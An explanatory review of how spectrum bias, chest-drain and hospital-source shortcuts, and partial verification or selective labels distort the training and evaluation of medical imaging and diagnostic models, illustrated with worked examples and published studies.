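Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the effect on real blood samples in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*. They evaluated coronavirus antibody tests on residents of a German county, most of them chosen without regard to whether they had ever been ill. The reference standard was a laboratory measurement of how well each person's blood neutralized a stand-in for the virus. They first calculated accuracy on the 856 people who had this measurement,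 weighted to represent all 4,185 participants. They then recalculated it without the 241 people who had intermediate values, leaving 615 who were clearly positive or clearly negative. They fixed the cut-offs in advance and ran the comparison only once.

| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all 856 people | Sensitivity, 615 clear-cut people |
|---|---|---|
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% |
| The researchers' own test (IgG) | 89.2% | 98.2% |
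| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% |
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% |

Specificity was already about 99% or higher and rose by less than 0.3 points. Without the intermediate samples, the results closely resembled the manufacturers' own figures, which probably came from symptomatic patients and pre-pandemic blood samples. The tests were the same in both calculations, so the whole gain is measurement error.

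### How missing cases change the rule a model learns

A model trained on a narrow range of cases can learn a different rule from one trained on the full range. In an invented example, half the patients with a disease have severe cases. Of these, 60% are scanned lying down because they are too weak to stand, compared with 10% of mild patients and 10% of healthy people. In a training set of severe patients and healthy people, lying down multiplies the odds of disease by 6 (60% / 10%). Adding the mild patients reduces this to 3.5 (35% / 10%). Lying down doesn't help distinguish mild patients from healthy people, because it is equally common in both groups.

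If a shadow appeared in 80% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones, a model would give it the same weight whether or not the training set included mild cases. Leaving out mild cases therefore adds weight only to features that are more common in severe cases. Similarly, leaving out difficult non-cases, such as people with a similar disease, adds weight to any feature that the similar disease shares with the target.

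In *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence*, Tseng, Shelly-Cohen and colleagues (2021) tested how the case mix affects a model that detects severe aortic stenosis from an electrocardiogram. Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and the reference standard was an ultrasound scan of the heart. The researchers used records of 258,607 Mayo Clinic patients, of whom 2.6% had severe stenosis. They trained one network to separate severe stenosis from everything else, including mild and moderate stenosis. They trained a second only on patients with severe stenosis or none, and left out those with certain other valve diseases.

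The table gives each network's AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random case above a random non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| | Tested on the full range | Tested on the extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the full range | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Trained on the extremes | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Training on the extremes lowered the score on the full range of patients by only 0.01. But a developer who had only the extreme patients would have reported a score of 0.91, which is 0.05 too high. The network trained on everyone scored barely higher on the extreme patients than on the full range, so those patients were not simply easier for any model. The network trained on the extremes seems to have learned something that helps mainly with patients like those it trained on. Tseng and colleagues note that the two ends of the range differed greatly in demographics and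 other illnesses. The group had previously trained networks to estimate age and sex from electrocardiograms, so a model may be able to detect such differences, but the study did not check whether the network used them.

The network trained on the extremes did worse mainly because of its threshold, not its ranking of patients. The researchers set each network's threshold for a positive result using patients like those in its training set. On the full range of patients, the network trained on the extremes caught 83% of severe cases with a specificity of 73%, while the other caught 80% with a specificity of 81%. Among the 102,926 test patients, it found about 80 more cases but raised about 8,000 more false alarms. Since the two networks rank patients almost equally well, a new threshold would remove most of this difference.

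Mild and moderate stenosis cannot explain all the false alarms. The second network's specificity had been 84% on the extremes. Patients with mild or moderate stenosis made up just under 10% of the non-cases in the full range, so even if the network had flagged every one of them, specificity would have fallen only to about 76%. The rest of the fall probably came from patients with other valve diseases, who were absent from the network's training data.

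Public datasets often lack difficult patients, both with and without the disease. Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues (2026) assessed 22 public collections of abdominal scans in *State of abdominal CT datasets*. They rated 12 as having a high risk of spectrum bias, meaning too narrow a range of cases. They rated 15 as high-risk for the non-cases, because these were all normal or lacked many of the conditions that doctors have to tell apart from the disease. Several collections consist of candidates for surgery, whose tumors were already known.

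### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Cases that doctors have already found and treated carry marks of the treatment. The best-studied example is the chest drain. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a tube to let it out. The tube shows up on later x-rays, so it marks patients whose diagnosis is already known. It is absent from the untreated patients a detection program is supposed to find.

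*Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) used x-rays from a Munich hospital, 677 with a pneumothorax on one side and 2,302 without any. A drain was present in 75% of the first group and 13% of the second. In this collection, a drain therefore multiplies the odds of a pneumothorax by about 6, and the lack of one divides them by about 3.5. A model that learned both facts would score well on similar x-rays. But in an emergency department, where no one has had a drain inserted yet, it would count the missing drain as evidence against a collapsed lung in every patient.

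*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern in a copy of CheXNet, a widely used network for reading chest x-rays. Its training data came from an archive of 112,120 images released by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it had missed had no chest drain. In the test set, 80% of pneumothorax cases had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

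The researchers called this kind of problem hidden stratification. One label covers several distinct groups of cases that nobody has labeled separately, and a good average hides poor results in one of them. This can occur without a proxy feature. A hip-fracture model in the same study had an AUC of 0.994 and caught 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones, which are harder to see.

The Munich data are evidence against a similar explanation for collapsed lungs, that those with drains are easier to detect because they are more visibly collapsed. Rueckel and colleagues found that the air gap was similarly wide in the two groups, exceeding 2 cm in 28% of cases with a drain and 32% of those without. Yet an early version of their program had an AUC of 0.77 for cases with a drain and 0.60 for cases without. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*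 likewise found that CheXNet did poorly on cases without drains, whatever the size of the collapse.

Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested the proxy more directly in *RadEdit*. They used an image generator to erase the pneumothorax from x-rays, with a mask to preserve the drain. The classifier still classified the edited images as showing a pneumothorax. This is stronger evidence than a difference between groups of patients, although it depends on the edits being realistic.

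More training data of the same kind did not remove the problem. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CheXpert, another public archive. They tested them on 300 pneumothorax cases with drains and then on 300 without, each time against 300 other x-rays that had no drain. With 4,000 training images, the AUC was 0.80 with drains and 0.70 without. With 24,000, it was 0.85 and 0.77. When they tested the networks trained on 24,000 images on NIH images, the gap was wider, with an AUC of 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without.

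Newer types of model have shown the same weakness. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, examined six models that had learned by matching images with text, mostly x-rays with their written reports. Five were better at detecting pneumothorax in cases with drains than in cases without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a score where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The exception, CXR-CLIP, was no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax in the study's main test, so its result is not good evidence that it avoided the weakness.

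Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, trained a new final layer for MedCLIP, one of those six models, and found an AUC of 0.84 with drains and 0.81 without. This small gap is weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on drains, because the researchers also split the x-rays without a pneumothorax by whether they showed a drain. Within each group, either everyone has a drain or no one does, so the drain can't help to tell the ill from the healthy, and a model could rely on it heavily and still show only a small gap. The drain labels were also unreliable. Another model had produced the labels for the x-rays without a pneumothorax, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers inspected.

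### Models that detect untreated cases

Some models do detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in patients without a drain. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, evaluated a commercial program trained to recognize 124 findings on chest x-rays. Three specialist radiologists, who could consult each patient's earlier and later scans, supplied the reference standard for 2,557 examinations. The program's AUC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without a drain. For tension pneumothorax, the most dangerous form, its AUC was 0.997.

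Seah and colleagues attribute this to the detailed labels. Drains were among the 124 findings, so the program had learned to treat a drain and a pneumothorax separately. They point out that performance dropped most, to 0.968, in patients who were not upright, the only group they examined that had no label in training. Their explanation is reasonable but untested, because they did not train a second version without the extra labels. The drop may also have occurred because a pneumothorax is harder to see when the patient is lying down.

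The study has other limits. The test patients came from the same population as the training patients, and most of the researchers worked for the vendor, although co-author Oakden-Rayner did not. The drain-free group excluded about 180 patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. A program that relied on drains would raise false alarms in these patients. The result is therefore good evidence that the program finds untreated cases, but it gives no separate figure for false alarms caused by drains.

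Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues measured those false alarms in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026). They built a system in which a doctor describes a medical model in ordinary language and an AI coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, develops it. One doctor warned the agent about drains. The NIH archive had no drain labels, so the agent trained a drain detector on a smaller dataset and used it to label the archive. The agent then balanced the training examples across the four combinations of drain and pneumothorax, and penalized the model for retaining information about drains.

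Without these steps, 40% of the model's false alarms were images with a drain. With them, the figure was 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains played no role. The share of missed cases that had no drain fell from 84% to 32%. The model also became better at detecting drain-free cases from elsewhere, with its AUC rising from 0.70 to 0.90 in patients from Nagoya, Japan, and from 0.87 to 0.96 in the public dataset VinDr-CXR.

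These figures depend on drain labels that a model predicted. Even after the correction, the new model was weaker on treated patients. At its default threshold, it caught 55% of collapsed lungs with a drain, compared with 68% of those without one. That is acceptable for finding new cases in an emergency department, but it would be a poor trade for checking whether a treated lung has re-expanded.

### When a narrow spectrum only inflates the score

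If a model would have learned the same rule from the full range of cases, a narrow range does no harm beyond inflating the score. This is nearly true when the evidence that separates the extremes also ranks the patients in between correctly. If moderate stenosis produces a weaker version of the same electrical signal as severe stenosis, a model trained on the extremes will still rank patients correctly, and the developer needs to correct only the threshold and the reported accuracy. The Mayo Clinic networks came close to this, with AUCs of 0.86 and 0.87 on the full range. A narrow range is also harmless if people use the model only within it. Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018), in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, built their model to prioritize the larger collapses and warned readers not to rely on it for small ones.

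A model learns a different rule when the cases in the sample share a feature for a reason that does not apply to the cases left out. For example, patients have chest drains because they were treated, so in untreated patients the drain is absent rather than harder to see. Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because a model that relies on drains may rank a healthy patient with a drain above an untreated patient with a collapsed lung.

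A developer cannot distinguish these situations using held-out data from the same narrow sample, and so needs at least some of the missing cases, with labels that identify them. The NIH archive contained those cases but lacked the labels.

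## What do models learn from the route by which cases reached the dataset?

A chest drain in a medical image shows that doctors have already treated the patient. Images also carry marks of where and how technicians took them, and sicker patients tend to go to particular hospitals, wards and machines. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) note in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* that hospitals use different scanners and protocols, which give their images a distinctive style, and that a hospital specializing in cancer has more patients with the disease than a community hospital. Referral bias can therefore teach a model to use the style of an image as a proxy for the diagnosis.

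Suppose a developer collects 1,000 scans from a specialist hospital, where 40% of patients are ill, and 1,000 from a community hospital, where 5% are ill. Every label is correct and neither hospital leaves anyone out. The odds of illness are still about 13 times as high for a scan in the specialist hospital's style as for one in the community hospital's style. A model that recognized only the style would have an AUC of 0.75 on the combined scans, but 0.5 within either hospital, because all scans from the same hospital share a style.

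Like the portable scanner in the earlier example, the style predicts illness only where patients reach the machines the same way they did in the training data. Even there, doctors learn nothing new from it, since they already know which hospital they work in.

In an early study of this problem, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest x-rays from three hospital systems to test how well networks trained on x-rays from some systems worked on x-rays from others. As the title indicates, the results varied. A later study of COVID-19 cites this work as showing that a model can learn to detect pneumonia from differences in the text on x-rays. Staff add that text when they take the image, so it can indicate where an x-ray came from but not what is wrong with the lungs.

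### COVID-19 x-rays from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers had few x-rays of infected patients. Many took all their positive cases from one source and all their negatives from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) call this near worst-case confounding, because any systematic difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly. They trained networks on two datasets in the same way as the published models.

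| | Positive cases | Negative cases |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 408 x-rays from journal figures and websites | 112,120 x-rays from one US hospital |
| Second dataset | 1,596 x-rays from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 x-rays from one hospital in Valencia |

The first dataset imitated the ones that developers had been using. The second was meant to be closer to ideal, because both halves came from one region and were published by one research team. The networks had AUCs above 0.99 on held-out x-rays from the dataset they had trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues describe this as losing half of the predictive performance, which fits if performance is measured from 0.5, the AUC of guessing.

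The second dataset was no better than the first, although the researchers had expected it to contain fewer false clues. Its positive cases came from more hospitals than its negative cases and from a different period, when imaging techniques may have been different.

The researchers checked several other possible causes of the drop on new data. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, showed the same drop, so the size of the network did not cause it. The labels also differed between the datasets. Journal figures probably show x-rays with visible signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the drop persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish x-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

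To find out what the networks were using, the researchers first made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the laterality marker, a letter that shows which side of the body is which, and arrows that appeared only in the images from journals and websites. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19.

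The researchers then trained image generators to make negative x-rays look positive and vice versa. The generators changed how opaque the lungs looked, a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The networks reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so the changes included most of the features the networks relied on.

Finally, the researchers edited individual features by hand. In one pair of x-rays, pasting the marker from the positive image onto the negative one raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to 50%. The reverse swap lowered the probability for the positive image only from over 99.99% to about 99%. Both swaps changed the output more than nearly all of 1,000 swaps of randomly chosen patches of the same size. In another negative x-ray, the researchers moved the shoulders to the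 top corners, where they tended to be in positive images. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than 600-fold, although the probability stayed below 1%. These edits show that the networks used the features, but a few images are not enough to establish how often the features determined the prediction.

Some proxies also work in the new hospital, so a test there can miss them. In both datasets, for example, shoulder position differed between positive and negative cases. In the Spanish data, the beam entered from the front in 58% of the positive x-rays but only 5% of the negative ones. Hospitals often use this view for patients too ill to go to the x-ray department. Networks trained to recognize this view, or a patient's sex, could also do so in data from elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of COVID-19. They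 measured the loss of half the performance on new data, but inferred that proxies account for part of the rest.

Other COVID-19 collections have this problem to varying degrees. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one possible proxy, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a model can separate a dataset's positive cases from its negative ones, the dataset contains that proxy. Sharpness and contrast both distinguished the classes in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Careful curation therefore seems worthwhile, although the three collections could still contain proxies that these models were not built to detect.

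The COVID-19 models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School that clinical use of the models was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed the disease with a laboratory test.

### Clinical history as a proxy

Patients' medical histories influence who gets an x-ray, and an image may reveal some of that history. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) tested how much of a model's accuracy depends on that history. They trained text classifiers to predict 13 findings on a new x-ray from the discharge summaries of the patient's earlier hospital stays. Without the image, the classifiers had an AUC of 0.71 for pneumothorax and 0.75 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). They were much weaker for some other findings, such as pneumonia (0.59).

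The researchers then evaluated an image model on pairs of patients, one with the finding and one without, whose histories made the finding about equally likely. Inferring the patients' histories from their images cannot help the model tell which of them has the finding. The model's AUC fell for all 13 findings, including from 0.88 to 0.72 for pneumothorax and from 0.92 to 0.85 for pleural effusion.

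A drawback of matching is that it changes which healthy patients are in the test. Patients with the finding are scarce, so the procedure keeps nearly all of them and selects the healthy patients with the most similar histories. Those healthy patients may have x-rays that are hard for anyone to read. For example, past lung disease may leave lasting changes that resemble a new illness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of these harder x-rays from reliance on proxies.

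They also tried a gentler correction that keeps every patient but weights each one by the overall frequency of the patient's label divided by that label's probability given the patient's history. Suppose 5% of all patients have a finding, but one patient's history suggests a 20% chance. If this patient has the finding, the weight is 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25. If not, it is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. Surprising cases count for more, and in the weighted data, history no longer predicts the label. The AUC again fell for every finding, but by less, and only six of the 13 declines were statistically significant. Those six tended to be the findings for which the text classifier's probabilities were most reliable, so errors in the weights may have hidden some of the effect.

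Together the two tests suggest that part of the model's accuracy depends on context, and that the matched comparison overstates how much. This matters even if the context is medically sound, because a radiologist who knows that a patient has had a collapsed lung before gains little from a model that infers the same history from the image. The model also ranked patients less well when their histories already suggested the finding. For edema (excess fluid in the lungs), its AUC was 0.90 in the quarter of patients with the lowest prior risk and 0.81 in the quarter with the highest.

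### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Larger and more general models still have this problem. A foundation model for pathology learns from a huge collection of tissue images, usually without diagnoses. It converts each small patch of tissue into a list of numbers, called a representation, and developers then train a simple classifier on those numbers to recognize a disease. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. The foundation model's training rewards capturing any recurring difference between images, so the model will learn differences in stain as well as in tissue.

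De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten pathology foundation models. They collected 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, with ten slides from each available combination of the two. A logistic regression on the models' representations identified the medical centre with 93% to 99% accuracy but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%. Some patches, however, may not have contained enough information to identify the cancer type.

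The researchers introduced a robustness index to compare the two influences. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar representations. The index is the number of these neighbours that have the same type of cancer, divided by the number that come from the same centre. An index above 1 means that biology has more influence than the centre on which patches a model represents similarly. The models scored from 0.74 to 1.2, and only Virchow2 exceeded 1.

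*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 20 models, with 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. It also changed the index, so the new scores are not comparable with the old. The new index counts only neighbours that match a patch in either biology or centre but not both, because the others do not show which influence is stronger. The score is the share of these neighbours that match in biology, so it runs from 0 to 1. The models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025). Models trained on more data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69), but none was fully robust. Further training brought scores towards 0.9 in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026).

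In the June 2026 version of their study, Kömen and colleagues report that a low index was associated with poorer performance on new data and with potentially dangerous diagnostic errors. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes one such error, in which a model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because the sample came from a hospital that had sent almost exclusively healthy samples.

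One weakness of the index is that its scores can be based on a minority of the images. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) calculated it for 20 models on Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node images, and got scores from 0.009 to 0.842. But no more than 46% of the images contributed to any model's score, and for one model fewer than 10% did, because the rest had no informative neighbours within the range that the index considers.

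They therefore proposed a margin that covers every image. It compares the average distance to the five nearest images with the same diagnosis from other centres, d(biology), with the average distance to the five nearest images with a different diagnosis from the same centre, d(centre):

margin = (d(centre) − d(biology)) / (d(centre) + d(biology))

The margin is positive if the images with the same diagnosis are closer. On Camelyon, the median margin was positive for 13 of the 20 models. Virchow2 tied for the highest median, but its margin was still zero or negative for 13% of images.

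### Is it harmless to encode the source?

A model that can identify which hospital an image came from does not necessarily use that information to make a diagnosis. De Jong and colleagues consider the objection that a general-purpose model should record every real difference between images, and that developers can deal with unwanted information when they train a classifier for a particular task. If 20% of patients at each of the two hospitals in the example were ill, image style would carry no information about illness, and the best classifier would give it no weight. On this view, encoding the source does harm only when source and label are correlated in the data for the task.

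Grisi and colleagues left the 20 models unchanged and trained simple classifiers on their representations, using a series of training sets in which the correlation between medical centre and diagnosis rose from zero to complete. They measured how much of its above-chance performance each classifier lost, compared with the one trained at zero correlation. Classifiers trained on the representations of models with higher margins lost less. Across three collections of images, the rank correlation between margin and performance retained was 0.88 to 0.93 when the test images came from the same centres as the training images. It was 0.64 to 0.85 for new centres, where performance also depends on how well a classifier generalises to unfamiliar images. At familiar centres, the robustness index predicted the losses about as well as the margin did.

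These results partly support the objection, because the measured losses came from adding a correlation. But they also show that the representation affects how much harm a given correlation does. All 20 models encoded the centre, which a simple classifier could identify on Camelyon with at least 91% accuracy. They differed in how strongly the centre affected their representations relative to the biology. A classifier could distinguish tumor from normal tissue with 97% accuracy using either CONCH or Hibou-L, but their median margins were 0.20 and −0.44. For a typical image in CONCH, the nearest images from the same centre with a different diagnosis were 1.5 times as far away as the nearest images from other centres with the same diagnosis. In Hibou-L, they were only 0.4 times as far away.

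The source can also influence errors when the task data contain no such correlation. For breast and colon cancer, de Jong and colleagues had the same number of slides from each of the five centres. They classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours. For the model Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest neighbours responsible for wrong answers came from the same centre as the patch, compared with the one in five expected if the centre had no influence. When a patch was hard to classify, its neighbours tended to come from its own centre, whatever their diagnosis.

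This finding applies most directly to classifiers that vote among neighbours. A logistic regression can learn to ignore the parts of a representation that encode the centre. De Jong and colleagues found that logistic regression tended to fail on the same patches that neighbour voting misclassified because of the centre, but those patches may have been harder to classify. The analysis also does not show how many errors would disappear if the models did not encode the centre, since a difficult patch might still be misclassified for another reason.

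Other results suggest that a model can strongly encode the source without performing worse. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on grading prostate cancer. HistoEncoder, trained on prostate tissue, was the most accurate both at identifying which slide a patch came from (90%) and at grading patches from slides its classifier had not seen (60%). Virchow2 identified the slide less accurately (81%) and tied for last place in grading (47%). The test used only nine slides from nine patients at one institution, and slides from different patients differ partly because of real biology. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance*, a study of soft-tissue tumors, several foundation models performed well despite changes in stain and scanner, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

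The objection is therefore mostly right about when a source signature becomes a proxy for the diagnosis. But the condition it relies on is hard to meet in medical data, because doctors refer different patients to different centres. De Jong and colleagues add that these referral patterns make the signature hard to remove afterwards, since the parts of a representation that encode the centre probably overlap with those that encode disease. Developers can also wrongly think the condition holds, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they expected x-rays from a single Spanish region to be largely free of false clues.

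## What happens when only some cases get a trustworthy label?

A developer may know which hospital every patient came from but not which patients are ill. Finding out may take a biopsy or an operation, which doctors mostly reserve for patients a cheaper test has already flagged. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing* (Cortes, Hrabak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of methods, including AI programs, for assessing thyroid lumps that a needle sample could not classify. It rated 31 of the studies at high risk of bias because only patients who had surgery got a definite diagnosis.

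When only some cases get a trustworthy label, the result is partial verification bias. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a test for the illness has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Doctors verify the diagnosis of everyone who tests positive, but of only a random 10% of those who test negative.

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test, verified | 80 | 90 |
| Negative test, verified | 2 | 81 |
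| Negative test, not verified | 18 | 729 |

A study that kept only the 253 verified patients would find a sensitivity of 97.6% (80/82) and a specificity of 47.4% (81/171).

### The Begg–Greenes correction

Each verified patient with a negative test stands for ten such patients. Counting each of them ten times gives 20 ill and 810 healthy patients with negative tests, which restores the true sensitivity and specificity. Begg and Greenes's correction gives the same answer by a different route. It takes the share of verified negatives who are ill, 2 of 83, and assumes that the same share holds for all 830:

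sensitivity = P(positive) × P(ill | positive, verified) / [P(positive) × P(ill | positive, verified) + P(negative) × P(ill | negative, verified)]

Here that is 0.17 × 0.471 / (0.17 × 0.471 + 0.83 × 0.024), or 80%.

The correction can change how we judge a test. *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) applied it to a study of diaphanography, which looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Only 88 of the 900 patients had a biopsy, and among them the test had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 80%. After correction, the sensitivity was 29% and the specificity was 97%.

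The corrected sensitivity is imprecise, though, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 45%, because it depends on very few patients. In the invented example, it depends on the two ill patients among the verified negatives. If chance had put only one there, the corrected sensitivity would have been 89%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which doctors verified 10%, mostly those with high test results. The true AUC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. A fully verified study of 100 people would have been about as precise.

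### Why a model that sees the test result is not misled

Sensitivity is the share of patients known to be ill who tested positive, whereas a model that predicts illness estimates the risk from the test result. Among verified patients with a negative test, 2 of 83 are ill, or 2.4%. Among all 1,000 patients, 20 of the 830 with a negative test are ill, also 2.4%. The risk after a positive test is 47% in both groups. As Arifin and Yusof note, estimates of these risks stay unbiased when verification depends only on the test result. A model trained on the verified patients would learn the right risks, even though estimates of the test's accuracy from the same patients would be badly wrong.

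This works only if the test result is one of the model's inputs. Suppose 20% of patients have an old scar that is unrelated to the illness but makes false alarms more common. The test wrongly flags 30% of healthy patients with a scar and 5% of those without one, which keeps the overall specificity at 90%. It catches 80% of ill patients in both groups. Doctors then verify a larger share of healthy patients with scars than of those without, because more of them test positive. On average, 20% of the verified patients with a scar are ill, compared with 39% of those without, although the true figure is 10% for both groups. A model given the scar but not the test result would wrongly predict a lower risk for patients with scars. A model given both would learn the correct risk for every combination.

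The model also needs some verified patients of each kind. If doctors never verified negative tests, the model would have to estimate the risk after a negative test by extrapolating from patients with positive tests.

### When doctors know something the data leave out

The Begg–Greenes correction assumes that illness affects who gets verified only through recorded information, as *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* explains. Statisticians call such missing labels "missing at random", even if doctors follow a strict rule to decide whom to verify. The assumption fails when doctors act on something they see but do not record, such as how ill a patient looks.

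Suppose that, among patients with negative tests, doctors verify only those who look ill, who include 12 of the 20 who are ill and 81 of the 810 who are healthy. The risk after a negative test then appears to be 12 / 93, or 12.9%, more than five times the true figure. Giving the model the test result does not help, because the test result no longer explains who got verified. The correction makes the sensitivity estimate worse, because it assumes that 12.9% of all 830 negatives are ill. It gives a sensitivity of 43%, whereas the uncorrected figure is 87% and the true one is 80%.

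Similarly, in the appendicitis study, 86% of the children who had surgery despite having no pain in the lower right abdomen had an inflamed appendix, presumably since surgeons had operated because of other signs.

Hidden information can also create a proxy feature. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients like those in the example. Hospital A verifies every negative test, and Hospital B verifies only the patients who look ill. Among verified patients with a negative test, 2.4% are ill at Hospital A and 12.9% at Hospital B. The odds of illness are six times as high at Hospital B because it verifies 60% of its ill patients with negative tests but only 10% of its healthy ones (the ratio in the selection formula). A model that can recognize the hospital from the style of its images would learn to add risk for Hospital B, although patients at the two hospitals are equally likely to be ill.

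*Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) found a real case of this in the records of 54,746 British women aged 45 or younger, about half of whom had a mammogram in the following ten years. Britain invites women for routine mammograms from the age of 50, and women who had one earlier were at much higher risk of breast cancer than untested women of the same age. A model fitted without outside information learned that breast cancer risk rises with age and then falls, which contradicts the medical evidence. The women who had mammograms showed the same misleading trend.

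The researchers corrected it by giving the model a figure from national statistics, that about 2% of all the women would develop breast cancer. The same method works in the invented example. A developer who knows that 100 of the 1,000 patients are ill, and that 80 of those tested positive, can work out that 20 of the 830 negatives are ill, regardless of which negatives the doctors verified. In the breast cancer study, the corrected model also had some success with untested women. Among those who returned for a later visit, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk were then diagnosed with cancer, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. But a single overall figure cannot correct every feature, and the model also relied on assumptions about which features influence testing.

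Without outside knowledge, partly labeled data may give only a range of possible answers. In one example, doctors verify the patients who look ill, which leaves 737 negative test results unverified. If all 737 patients were healthy, the test's sensitivity would be 87%, and if all were ill, it would be 10%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for comparisons between algorithms and human decision-makers who have extra information. It obtains exact answers only by assuming that labels are missing at random and that every kind of case has some chance of getting one. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives ranges for the risk of rare, severe losses and calculates which additional outcomes, if observed, would narrow the range most for their cost.

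### Selective labels in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers call this situation the selective labels problem, in which someone's decision determines whether an outcome becomes known. Their main example is bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come back for trial. Equating this with partial verification is an inference from the two definitions, but the arithmetic is the same. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that a model trained on such data estimates how likely the outcome is for a person whom an expert has already selected, rather than for any given person.

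How much this distorts a model's measured performance depends on why some cases get labels and others don't. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated 10,000 patients and a model that predicted each patient's risk exactly. They hid some of the labels in five different ways and scored the model on the rest.

| Patients with labels | AUC | Share of flagged patients who are ill | The model's risk estimates |
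|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.84 | 75% | Correct |
| A random half | 0.84 | 75% | Look correct |
| Mostly hard to classify | 0.68 | 63% | Look correct |
| Mostly easy to classify | 0.91 | 85% | Look correct |
| All the healthy, half the ill | 0.84 | 61% | Look too high |
| All the ill, half the healthy | 0.84 | 86% | Look too low |

The AUC was wrong when selection depended on the recorded features, which determine how hard a patient is to classify, but the risks were still right. Selection that depended on the diagnosis made the risks look wrong without affecting the accuracy of the AUC. The researchers corrected every measure by weighting each patient by the inverse of the chance of having a label, but they knew those chances exactly because they had set them.

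### Models that shape their own labels

A model in use can affect which cases get labels. Corbin and colleagues trained three models on Stanford hospital records to predict whether a blood test (for hematocrit, troponin I or sodium) would come back abnormal. They simulated an alert that told doctors to skip the test whenever the model was confident of the result. Skipped tests leave no labels, so the only labeled cases left were those where the model was uncertain. The AUC measured on these cases was up to 20% too low, although the model had not changed. A hospital that monitored the model this way might withdraw it even though it still worked.

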